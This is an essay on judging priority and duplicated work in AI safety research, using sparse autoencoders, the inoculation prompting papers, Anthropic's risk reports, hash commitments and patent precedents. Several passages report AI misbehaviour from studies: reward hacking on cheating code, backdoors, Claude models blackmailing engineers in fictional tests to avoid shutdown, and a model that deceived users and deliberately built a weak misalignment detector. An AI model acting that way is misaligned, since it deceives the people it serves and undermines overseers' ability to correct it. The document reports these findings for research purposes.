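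The rules determine what reviewers may demand, mostly regardless of what the authors knew. An author who reads a rival's preprint on the day it appears and copies the idea that week may still be inside the window for contemporaneous work. NeurIPS tried to close this gap in its 2024 call by stating that any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, whatever its date. It also promised extra scrutiny of submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous papers. But reviewers cannot directly see what influenced a submission, so they still depend largely on what the authors disclose.

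### Sparse autoencoders in 2022 and 2023

The two interface papers come in the same order whether an assessor dates them by preprint or by formal publication. But in the early history of sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models, which work came first depends on which trace the assessor uses.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, lists *Toy Models of Superposition* under September 2022. The team studied superposition in small artificial models. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposing sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition. They worked mostly with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer, and included some tentative results from a small language model.

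In May 2023, Anthropic announced that it was concentrating on dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders. In June, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, working outside the frontier labs, posted replications of the interim report, first on artificial data and then on small language models. Further posts in July described interpretable features. Cunningham, Riggs and three co-authors posted a full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, to a preprint server on September 15. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

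| Trace chosen | Who comes first |
|---|---|
| Published study of the underlying problem | Anthropic, September 2022 |
| Public report proposing sparse autoencoders as the solution | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022 |
| Public announcement of a large-scale study | Anthropic, May 2023 |
| Full paper on language models | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 |
| Peer-reviewed publication | Cunningham and colleagues, at ICLR in May 2024 |

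Each row is a fair answer to a slightly different question. Related work predates even December 2022, since Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied another form of dictionary learning to language models in 2021. Someone who searched only for papers would miss the forum posts and probably conclude that the outside work began in September 2023, nine months too late.

Anthropic's work is harder to date because the company publishes it on its own site. The interpretability team explains on the Transformer Circuits Thread that it would previously have submitted its articles to *Distill*, an online journal, but that *Distill* is on hiatus, so the team now creates its own websites. As a result, the articles have no submission record and no series of versions timestamped by an outside server, and the site's index lists them only by month.

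Anthropic's admission in May that it had no persuasive result yet is fairly credible, because a lab that wanted to claim priority would have had no reason to understate its progress. Anthropic therefore probably reached its main finding between late May and early October. The outside team's July posts show that it had found its first interpretable features by then. These date ranges overlap, so Anthropic could have reached its finding before or after the outside team. The gap of about three weeks between the two papers shows only which team finished writing first.

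The dates are better evidence of where the ideas came from. Cunningham and Riggs described their June posts as replications of the interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, which Anthropic had credited in May. Both later projects therefore drew on the report, and neither duplicated its proposal in the sense that matters here.

Public traces cannot show whether the two later projects were independent of each other. From late May the outside team could read that Anthropic was planning a large study, and from June Anthropic could read the outside team's results as they appeared. Each team may have ignored the other's posts, but each had about three months to read them before either published its paper.

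## Reading concurrent-work notes and acknowledgements

Dates can show that two projects overlapped, but they rarely show whether the groups were in touch. To find that out, an assessor usually has to start with what the groups wrote about each other in their concurrent-work notes and acknowledgements.

The shortest notes contain little more than the word "concurrent". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) introduces a paper by Ward and colleagues with "In concurrent work", and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) introduces one by O'Brien and colleagues with "Concurrent work by". With such a phrase alone, the authors claim only that the other paper appeared at about the same time as theirs. They could have found it the night before a deadline or known about the project for six months.

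Some authors add that they learned of the other project late, which is a stronger claim because it implies that they had already done most of their own work. But they seldom give a date, and they may have picked up the idea early even if they learned of the project late. A researcher could hear an idea at a workshop in May, start work on it in June, and discover only in September that the person who suggested it belongs to a team working on the same thing.

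Authors may claim to have worked independently, without any contact with the other group. One old email could disprove this, so careful authors don't claim it lightly. But they can only report what they remember, and people sometimes forget that an idea came from somebody else. On a paper with a dozen authors, whoever writes the note may also not know whom the others have talked to.

Occasionally the authors report that the two groups found each other before publishing and agreed on how to proceed. This is the most useful kind of note for an assessor because the other group can contradict it. It supports the claim that both groups were already at work when they met, but because they were then in contact, anything either group did afterwards may have been influenced by the other.

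| What the authors write | What they gain | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The other work is concurrent | A reason for not having compared their results with it | The first versions of both papers |
| They learned of it late | Credit for having done the work themselves | Drafts and messages from before they learned of it |
| They worked independently | A full share of the credit for the idea | The other group's account and any shared contacts |
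| The groups found each other and coordinated | Joint attention, and no race to publish first | The other group's account and dated messages between the groups |

Calling another paper "concurrent" can help authors in peer review, since many conferences don't expect them to have beaten a contemporaneous paper. Authors also use the note to explain why their own paper is still worth reading, so they tend to describe what the other paper lacks. Coordinating with the other group looks more generous, and often is, but both groups benefit if the field learns one name for a technique and cites their papers together.

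A reader can check very little of this from the paper alone, because only the authors, the rival group and whoever told them know when the authors heard about the rival work. But a reader can check whether the note was in the first version, whether the paper cites earlier posts by the other group, and whether any of the same people are named in both groups' work.

### The inoculation prompting papers

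In early October 2025, two teams released papers on the same technique on the same day, and both titles began with its name, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reported work done at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reported work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic funds and supervises researchers for a few months.

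Inoculation prompting is a technique for training a model on flawed examples. Suppose a developer has a set of programming solutions that all cheat by returning the one answer the visible test expects. A model fine-tuned on them will normally learn to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds a line to each training problem asking for code that passes only the given test. After training, the developer leaves the line out, and the model cheats less than it would have if it had been trained without it. Both teams suggest roughly the same explanation. If the model already cheats when asked to, it has little to learn about cheating from the examples, so training changes its general behavior less.

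Wichers and colleagues tried four such instructions on a small open model trained only on cheating solutions. All four reduced the cheating, and with two of them the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and in use. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

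The two papers make nearly the same central claim, that asking for an unwanted trait during training makes the trait weaker afterwards. On the scale from the emergent misalignment comparison, the question, the method and the finding would each score 2. The conditions would score 1, because the teams tested different problems. Tan's team worked on emergent misalignment, on backdoors (bad behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), and on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Wichers's team worked on cheating in code, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics and toxic replies on Reddit. Tan's team put the instruction in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, while Wichers's team put it in the user's message, because in early tests this did less damage to the model's abilities.

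Later authors seem to regard the papers as one discovery. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* and *Don't Inoculate Everything* both cite them side by side for the technique, the pattern Bikard's program looks for. Both date Tan's paper to 2026 and Wichers's to 2025, presumably because Tan's later appeared at a conference or in a journal. Those years alone would make the two papers look a year apart.

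Each paper added something the other lacked. Wichers's team measured whether the model still learned the intended skill, and found that the instructions that best provoked the bad behaviour before training were usually the best inoculations. Tan's team tested the backdoors. The teams also disagreed about mixed data in the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers. A member of Tan's team reported that in the backdoor experiments, where half the examples were harmless, a general instruction about malicious behaviour worked much worse than one that also mentioned the trigger. A member of Wichers's team had mixed correct and cheating solutions in equal parts, and all three instructions he tried had worked well. He suggested follow-up experiments. If one team had dropped its project on hearing of the other's, this disagreement might have taken much longer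 to emerge.

### What the teams wrote about each other

The note in Tan's paper is the weakest kind. It describes the paper by Wichers and colleagues as concurrent work with small, open-source models in additional settings, but someone who read only Tan's paper wouldn't learn how the groups came to know of each other. In their related-work section, Wichers and colleagues also call Tan's paper concurrent, and add that, unlike theirs, it doesn't measure the effect on a model's ability to learn new skills. Each team described the other's work fairly and, no doubt deliberately, drew attention to what its own paper added.

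The most informative statements are outside the main text. Wichers's team writes in its acknowledgements that Daniel Tan suggested the name "inoculation prompting" when the team discovered that both groups were testing the same idea. In a footnote to the joint announcement, its author says the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, but early enough to agree on a name and release the papers together. The author also thanks everyone for caring more about the work's effect than about personal credit.

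The footnote doesn't date the discovery. Its author refers to "Daniel's group" in the third person and so probably belonged to the other team, which would make the fullest account one-sided. Tan's team could easily have objected, since one of its members was answering questions under the same post. The naming is better evidence, because Wichers's team gained nothing by saying that the name for its technique came from a rival.

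Wichers and colleagues also call a third paper "concurrent" in the same paragraph. That paper, by Azarbal and seven co-authors, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by giving the model one prompt when it produces answers and a different one when it is trained on them. Nevan Wichers, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz are authors of both papers, and Azarbal and Gillioz advised on Wichers's, so "concurrent" can only mean that the projects ran at the same time. A program that counted each concurrent-work note as an independent discovery would be wrong here. It would make the same mistake with Anthropic's blog post about the work, in which Wichers and colleagues describe both other papers as concurrent.

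Part of the idea was public before either team released anything. When Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, they also ran a version of the experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model trained on that version did not become misaligned. Both teams cite this result, and Wichers and colleagues treat it as an instance of their own technique. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had helped write Betley's paper, so they didn't need to hear about the effect from anyone at Anthropic. Wichers's team could have read about it months before October.

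On August 14, 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) described almost the reverse procedure in a public post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model write solutions under a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest solutions, and trained the model on those without the prompt. The model cheated more. Tan's team cites the post, so by October it had seen work by two members of the other team. Someone who understood why removing the prompt made cheating worse might well have thought of adding one. In the comments, a reader told the authors that they had rediscovered "prompt self-distillation", a trick for getting a model to behave as if a prompt were still there, and one of them agreed that their method was a variant of it.

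An assessor should set aside whatever both groups inherited, so the educational-prompt result can't count toward the match. The groups still share the step from one observation about insecure code to a general method for suppressing unwanted traits. That step was a real but small advance, and it would not be surprising if two groups made it independently within a few months of each other.

### Looking for a route the idea could have taken

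Acknowledgements are most useful when the assessor reads them alongside the author lists for both papers, because a mentor may be an author of one paper and only be thanked in the other. For each paper, the assessor should list the authors, the people they thank, their mentors, workplaces and funders, any donors of computing time, and any training programme the authors attended. The assessor should then mark every name that appears on both lists, and everyone on one list who has recently written a paper with someone on the other.

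A name that appears in both papers' acknowledgements shows only a possible link. To have carried an idea from one group to the other, the person or organisation must have known the idea, been in touch with the second group before that group had it, and passed it on. A mentor who met both groups every week could easily have done all three. A funder may have read two proposals and discussed neither with the other applicant, and a company that donates computing time may know little more than a project's title.

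| Shared link | Connection to Tan's team | Connection to Wichers's team | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Marks of Anthropic | The team thanks him for feedback and discussions | He is an author and advised the project | When the discussions took place |
| MATS, a training programme | It lists Tan as a fellow | Five authors give it as their affiliation | Whether Tan's time there overlapped with theirs |
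| Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher | The team thanks him, and he wrote the emergent misalignment paper with Tan | He has written papers with Marks and with Henry Sleight, another of the authors | Whether he knew of either project early on |

Marks is the closest link between the teams, because he advised one and talked to the other. He was probably thanked for taking part in the conversations in which the groups discovered their overlap and agreed on what to do. He may also have commented on a draft, or talked to Tan's team about something else. Nothing suggests that he carried the idea from one team to the other. But acknowledgements have no dates, so they can't show that the conversations came late. An assessor who wanted to know would have to ask Marks or Tan.

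A shared MATS affiliation is weaker evidence of contact than it looks. MATS runs twelve-week courses in Berkeley that match new researchers with mentors, and some participants then spend six to twelve months in London. Two fellows may have worked side by side or attended years apart. The MATS website lists Tan and colleagues' paper under Tan's name as a fellow, although the team did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute also lists the paper on its site. Organisations often claim papers by people who were there only briefly, so a listing shows that a connection exists but not what it involved.

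Papers in a small field also often share names by chance. If two unrelated papers each thank ten people chosen at random from 500 researchers, there is an 18 percent chance that they share at least one name. If the ten are chosen from the 50 researchers whom everybody asks for comments, the chance is 92 percent. An assessor can get a rough baseline by making the same lists for a few papers on other subjects by similar teams. If those papers share as many names with Tan's paper as Wichers's paper does, the overlap shows only that everyone works in the same field.

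### What acknowledgements record and omit

Blaise Cronin, an information scientist who began classifying acknowledgements in the early 1990s, separated thanks for money, equipment, clerical work, technical help and moral support from thanks for "peer interactive communication", meaning comments and discussion among colleagues. Ideas are most likely to spread through this kind of communication, but a line thanking someone for "helpful discussions" could refer to months of advice or to one remark over lunch.

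Authors also thank some people much more often than others. In 2004 the computer scientists C. Lee Giles and Isaac Councill used software to extract acknowledgements from a large library of computer science papers, and found that the person thanked most often was Olivier Danvy, a programming languages researcher. Two papers that both thank someone like Danvy have less in common than two that both thank a doctoral student whom no other paper thanks.

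An assessor of AI safety research has to read acknowledgements one at a time, because large databases leave out too many of them. Web of Science, which many studies of acknowledgements rely on, has mostly collected them only from papers that name a funder, so it misses many that thank people but name no funder. It also doesn't cover forum posts, where much of this research first appears.

The people missing from a paper's acknowledgements may matter more than those named. Authors forget conversations, and they are probably more likely to thank someone who sent four pages of comments than someone who made the decisive suggestion in passing. Many medical journals ask authors to get permission from the people they thank, because readers may take a name as an endorsement. A lab employee who has talked too freely about internal work has an even stronger reason to stay off the list. Conferences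 that review papers anonymously tell authors to leave acknowledgements out of the submission, so authors often write them last, when early conversations are hardest to remember.

An absent name therefore doesn't show that there was no contact. Wichers's team thanks only Tan, but its eleven members almost certainly talked to other people during the project. The team had made its advisers authors, which left fewer people to thank. Tan's team doesn't thank Azarbal or Gillioz. The following January, however, a co-author of one of the inoculation papers thanked both of them, along with Tan and his co-author Maxime Riché, in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*. People from the two teams were clearly in touch by then, but that may well be a result of the joint release, so it doesn't show that they were in touch the previous summer.

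An omission is still some evidence when the authors would have had a strong reason to mention someone. If a team thanks thirty people by name, including some who only corrected the spelling, but leaves out a known mentor, the omission is odd enough to ask about. The same omission means nothing if the team thanks nobody.

A shared mentor doesn't prove that an idea passed between groups. Mentors who work with several teams often keep each team's plans confidential, and those at a lab may be required to. Two students of one mentor may also reach the same idea because they have read the same papers and learned to ask the same questions. Their work would still be independent, but the overlap would not be a surprising coincidence. A shared mentor does matter when judging whether duplicated effort was avoidable, because the mentor may have been able to tell one group to stop.

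### Grading the inoculation case

It is not obvious that this case involved a lab and an outside team. Wichers's paper has eleven authors, and only the two who advised list Anthropic as their affiliation. Three people from MATS built the first working version. Wichers and Aram Ebtekar, the two Anthropic Fellows, then ran the paper's experiments with advice from people at Redwood Research, Constellation and Anthropic. But the project was part of Anthropic's programme, and the company published an account of it on its research blog on October 16. Whether the fellows count as outside researchers depends partly on how much their supervisors told them about other work at Anthropic.

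This case is best described as duplication between a team supervised by a lab and an outside team. Anyone counting duplication between labs and outsiders should decide in advance whether to include fellowship projects, and apply that decision to all of them. The case gives no evidence of what Anthropic's permanent staff already knew about the technique, which the company later used in training its own models.

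This is a probable case of duplication. The central results match, and the two teams' conduct supports the account in the footnote. Tan's team let Wichers's team use its name for the technique and released its paper on the same day, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the other team had taken the idea. Wichers's team credited Tan for the name. Each team's support for the other is fairly good evidence, because each had something to lose by conceding that its rival had got there separately. An assessor who gives no weight to this conduct could rate duplication only as possible, since no public document dates either team's first successful experiment.

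Two records would raise the grade most. The first is the groups' earliest message to each other about their overlap, which would replace "late" with a date. The second is a dated file from each team, made before that message, showing a successful result. Wichers's team has published its code, but a code history that the team controls can't settle the dates by itself.

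## Testing a claim that a result was known internally

The two inoculation papers show what a team supervised by Anthropic had done by October 2025, but not what the company's permanent staff already knew. The same uncertainty arises whenever a lab employee responds to an outside paper by saying the lab had the result first. An assessor has to work out how much the speaker claims the lab knew, then look for evidence that doesn't rest on the speaker's word.

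A claim that a result was "known" internally can mean anything from someone having a hunch to the lab changing a product because of the result. Dividing this range into five stages is enough for most cases. The table applies the stages to the hypothetical lab whose lie-detecting probes failed after fine-tuning.

| Stage | What happened at the lab | What hearing of it would have saved the academics |
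|---|---|---|
| Suspected | An engineer remarked that fine-tuning would probably break the probes | Almost nothing, since they suspected it too |
| Seen | One probe failed after one training run, and nobody followed it up | A few days of deciding where to look |
| Tested | Staff fine-tuned several models and measured the probes each time | Much of the experimental work, if someone passed on the settings as well as the answer |
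| Written up | A memo recorded the methods and numbers | Nearly everything except a check that the memo was right |
| Acted on | The lab stopped relying on old probes after fine-tuning | Anything from very little to nearly everything, depending on what lay behind the decision |

The largest jump in value is between "seen" and "tested". One failed probe might be a bug, so the academics would still have had to run their whole study to find out whether the result was real. "Acted on" comes last because a lab rarely changes its practice over a result nobody took seriously. But a lab can also act on a hunch as a precaution, so an outsider would learn more from a good memo about the result than from news that the lab changed its practice.

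Each stage of the work needs its own date, because a fair comparison uses the dates on which the two groups reached the same stage. Suppose the lab saw a probe fail in October but did not test the problem properly until the following February, while the academics ran their tests in November. The employee who says "we had it in October" is sincere, but the academics were first to have a result that anyone could rely on.

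### What labs have put in writing

Anthropic's reports contain examples of every stage. None of these statements was written in reply to an outside paper, so the writers were not competing for priority when they chose their words.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses bad behaviour that a model picks up from the general text it first trains on and that later training fails to remove. It says "we believe that this mechanism is the root cause of agentic blackmail" in Claude models, some of which had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The passage gives no experiment or date, so its wording alone shows only that the lab suspected this cause.

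Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) published the experiments a month later in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had considered whether the blackmail came from rewards in the safety training, from other parts of the training, or from gaps in the safety training that left the model to fall back on what it had learned earlier. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible, partly because better safety data reduced the behaviour and the improvement survived later training. They also write that the methods in the post had improved Claude models since Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Much of this work was therefore probably complete when the company wrote "we believe" in April. The wording of a claim shows only the minimum that a lab knew, and its research may have been several stages further along.

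Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6 briefly mentions a result that the lab had seen but not explained. During training, the model's scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons showed "unexplained modest regressions". Anthropic did not believe that the model was underperforming on purpose, but it offered no other cause. If an outside researcher later explained drops of this kind, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had noticed them, but not that it had already explained them.

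In the same report, Anthropic describes deliberately trying to train misaligned models. It had not found that "small modifications to our production training processes" readily made a model coherently or subtly misaligned. It cites three published studies in support, which mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. But it doesn't list the modifications it tried, so an outside team planning to try one of them can't tell whether it would be repeating a failure. Negative results probably cause a good deal of duplication that never comes to light, because neither side has much reason to publish them.

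Several footnotes in the two risk reports mark places where Anthropic removed text to protect intellectual property. The removed text certainly existed by the date of the report, but nobody outside the lab can tell what result it contains. If a lab employee later claimed that a redacted passage anticipated somebody's paper, nobody outside could check the claim until the lab showed the passage to someone.

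Kutasov and colleagues give the clearest case of a result that the lab acted on. They built tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the blackmail test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They write that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are "the only production models that were ever trained on this distribution". This statement is unusually easy to date because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the scenarios must have existed by then, more than seven months before the post.

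But using the scenarios in a product did not mean the method was good. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the test, yet it misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. In separate experiments, they trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 such scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they added instructions that drew out the assistant's ethical reasoning, then removed them before training, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

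Anthropic then tried training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the blackmail scenarios. An outsider who had heard only that Anthropic trained its models on blackmail scenarios might have copied the less efficient method. Knowing how the two methods compared would have saved that person months, but the comparison became public only with the post.

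### A borderline case from January 2026

The same post could lead someone to claim that Anthropic had anticipated an outside paper, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI. They found that discussion of AI in the training data contributes to misalignment, and described their work as the first controlled study of the question.

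The lab's results are similar. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. With a large, well-made collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

Both groups changed a model's behaviour by changing what it read about AI. Tice and colleagues varied the text used in initial training, while the Anthropic team further trained models that had already finished that stage. Someone deciding what to put in the initial training data would still have needed the outside paper.

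The dates are also less clear than they look. Opus 4.5 came out two months before the outside paper, but Kutasov and colleagues don't say that it was trained on the stories. They credit "methods discussed in this post" as a group, together with more ordinary improvements. They name the exact models when discussing the blackmail scenarios, so the vagueness here matters.

Part of the idea was also public by then. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that training a model on documents that discuss its tendency to cheat, without showing it cheating, could raise or lower the amount of cheating. They asked readers to treat this as preliminary. Anyone could have built on it, so it counts as a shared starting point. That leaves one claim that may have been duplicated. To raise the grade, Anthropic would have to say which of its models was the first trained on the stories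 and let someone confirm it.

### When Anthropic began using inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a better-documented example of a lab acting on a result, but the most important date is still unknown. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat in realistic programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model went on to deceive its users and, when researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating during training made the wider misbehaviour worse, while prompts that permitted cheating greatly reduced it.

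The Decoder adds that Anthropic "already uses this technique during real Claude training" as a backstop for undetected cheating, but gives no start date. "Already" puts the start before the November announcement, but it could have been three weeks before or a year before.

In a later report, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it applied the technique "in our highest-risk settings" when training Opus 4.6. A footnote describes one such setting. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each of its reinforcement-learning tasks for whether it might encourage a model to seek power, and the highest scores, none above 18 out of 100, went to mathematics problems whose prompts used inoculation. In April Anthropic called the technique "a backup mitigation for misaligned generalization" in Mythos Preview. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* fairly cites both reports as evidence of production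 use, but neither passage gives a start date.

In the October 16 blog post about *Inoculation prompting*, a project by Anthropic's fellows, the team wrote that it had studied the technique only in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples, and that "future work could study similar techniques" in online reinforcement learning. The team did not mention production use. An assessor could infer that Anthropic wasn't yet using the method to train Claude, and might treat October 16 as the earliest possible date for that use.

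That inference is weak. The company reported large reinforcement-learning experiments with the technique only a month later, and it seems unlikely that its staff planned, ran and wrote up all of them after October 16. The sentence about future work probably describes the limits of one project. Some of the researchers on that project may not have known what other teams were doing, and those who did may not have been free to mention it.

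So Anthropic had acted on the technique by November 2025, and Opus 4.6 is the first model for which it has described using it. It remains unclear whether anyone on its permanent staff had the technique before Tan's team did. Anthropic doesn't claim this in any of these passages, and the phrase "already uses" doesn't imply that it had the technique before the papers.

### Ranking the support

Evidence for a claim that a lab had a result first can be ranked roughly by how hard it would be to produce after the fact.

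| Support | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Somebody is willing to make the claim | Everything else |
| Several consistent accounts | One person's faulty memory is a less likely explanation | Whether the speakers have compared stories |
| Contemporaneous records | Wording from before anyone knew that it would matter | Whether the lab has shown a fair selection, and whether the dates are genuine |
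| A cryptographic hash published earlier | A particular text existed by a date the lab can't change | Whether the text is true, who wrote it and what other texts the lab committed to |
| A trace in a released product | The makers used the result, or something with the same effect | Whether they understood it or found it themselves |
| Inspection by an outsider | Someone with no stake has searched the lab's records | Anything the inspector could not see or may not report |

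If the only evidence is matching accounts from current employees, the case stays at "possible", because the date of the internal result still depends on the lab's word. Published screenshots of an old experiment log are better evidence, but the lab chose them and holds the originals. The case becomes "probable" when someone outside the lab confirms the date.

### Committing to a result without revealing it

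A lab can publish a hash of a result it wants to keep private, then use the hash later to prove that it had the result. A hash is a short string of characters that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from a file of any length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two different files with the same hash.

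To commit to a memo, the lab joins it to a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the memo, r is the random string, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The lab publishes c somewhere it can't backdate, such as a newspaper or another organisation's timestamping service, and keeps m and r secret. When it later releases them, anyone can hash them and check whether the result matches c. Without the random string, a rival who suspected that the memo said "fine-tuning breaks the probes" could hash a thousand versions of that sentence and look for a match.

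Long before computers, scientists made similar commitments with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later revealed that they spelled "ut tensio, sic vis", his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Anagrams are poor commitments because the same letters can make another sentence. When Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn in an anagram, Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Modern hash functions remove this ambiguity.

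A matching hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published, and that whoever published the hash had the text or got the hash from someone who did. But the experiment described in the memo may never have taken place. The hash also doesn't show how many people had read the memo, or whether its authors took the idea from a visiting academic.

A dishonest lab could also commit to every possible result. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the lab could publish 1,024 hashes and later open only the correct one. An assessor should therefore ask how many commitments the lab has made and what became of the unopened ones. A lab can do the same with a single published hash by combining the hashes of many files into one and later revealing only the file that suits it.

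The academics can't learn the result from a hash, so even if the lab's commitment is honest, they would run the same experiments and learn of the earlier memo only when the lab revealed it. An assessor can use hashes to date a held result and help settle who came first, but preventing duplication requires telling people what the result is.

### How patent courts and bug bounties handle the same claim

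For more than a century, until 2013, the United States generally gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival filed sooner. Inventors had a strong financial reason to remember their inventions as earlier than they were, so the courts refused to rely on an inventor's testimony alone.

For the first step, conception, the courts also required the inventor to have a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", not just a hunch. Making the invention work was a separate step with its own date. The two steps correspond loosely to having an idea and testing it, although an AI safety finding often has no content until someone runs the experiment.

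The factors for judging supporting evidence in the appeals court's decision in Price v. Symsek (1993) included how the witness was connected to the inventor, how long ago the events took place, how detailed the testimony was, and whether the witness had anything to gain. Judges favoured documents made at the time. An inventor's own notebook was not enough if nobody else had witnessed it, so company researchers used to have colleagues sign and date the pages.

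In a later case, Woodland Trust v. Flowertree Nursery (1998), four witnesses testified that growers had used a patented method of protecting plants from frost decades before. All four had personal or business ties to the accused nursery, and none could produce a document. The court rejected the defence. It didn't have to find that anyone was lying, since friendly witnesses recalling distant events can agree and still be wrong. The same caution applies when three colleagues support someone's claim that their lab already knew a result. There is even less reason to accept the claim without records if the lab must have kept logs.

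Under patent law, someone who invented first but "abandoned, suppressed, or concealed" the invention could also lose priority to a later inventor who made it public. That rule decides who deserves the reward, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether work was duplicated. If a lab hid a result for two years, an outside team that then reached the same result still repeated the lab's work.

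The corroboration standard is stricter than an assessor of AI research usually needs, because courts use it to decide whether someone keeps their property. An assessor making an informal judgement can easily borrow two of its checks: whether a record was made before the outside paper appeared, and whether the person vouching for that record belongs to the same team or would share the credit.

Bug bounty programmes decide such claims more quickly and on a much larger scale. A software company pays outside researchers to report security flaws, but normally only for the first report of each flaw. It marks later reports as duplicates, and it may also mark the first report as a duplicate if its own staff had already found the flaw. Researchers complain about these rejections because the company decides whether a report is a duplicate and saves money when it decides that it is.

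When a bug report duplicates one from another researcher, a bounty platform can link the two and show when the first was submitted. An internal finding is harder to check. The company can show the researcher the number and creation date of its internal bug tracker entry, but if it doesn't, the researcher has to take its word or ask the platform to mediate. An AI lab employee who wants to say "we had this" could easily provide similar evidence by quoting the title and date of the internal document, even if its contents have to stay private.

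Bounty programmes also usually treat two reports as duplicates if one repair would fix both, even if the reports look different. Reports about the same page of a website are separate if they need separate repairs. A similar test for research is whether the outside team could have used the lab's version instead of its own. It could not have used a ticket that only said "probe looks odd after fine-tuning".

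### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Some secret discoveries have eventually come out with enough evidence to judge them. The best known was made at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Traditional encryption requires two people to share a secret key before they can communicate safely. In 1970 GCHQ's James Ellis wrote an internal paper arguing that this wasn't necessary, because the receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. Ellis proved that such a system was possible in principle but had no practical way to build it.

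His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, using the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Early the next year Malcolm Williamson described a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a key-agreement method like Williamson's in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a system essentially the same as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997.

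On the scale of internal knowledge, GCHQ had written up the results but had made little use of them. Ellis's paper contained a proof, so it was far more than a suspicion. Cocks solved the problem in an evening when he heard about it, while Diffie had spent years working towards the idea Ellis had already written down. Reading GCHQ's papers in 1974 would have saved the American researchers most of their work.

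The evidence for GCHQ's claim is good because the discovery left several dated papers by different authors, each covering a separate step and written for colleagues before anyone had published. GCHQ probably could not have invented the sequence later without somebody noticing. Diffie, a rival, also provides some support. He had heard rumours of Ellis's work and visited him in 1982, fifteen years before the disclosure. Ellis would not discuss it properly but reportedly told Diffie that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

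Because GCHQ itself released the papers, a strict assessor might grade the case as only probable. Diffie's account brings it close to established. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that his agency had the idea in the 1960s. The NSA has never released papers comparable to GCHQ's, so his claim remains an assertion, though he may well be right.

### The design of the DES cipher

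In the other case, the evidence that the result was known internally came from the product. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which American banks and government offices used for decades. DES scrambles each block of data in sixteen rounds, using small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM did not fully explain how it had chosen the tables, and the NSA had advised on the design, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

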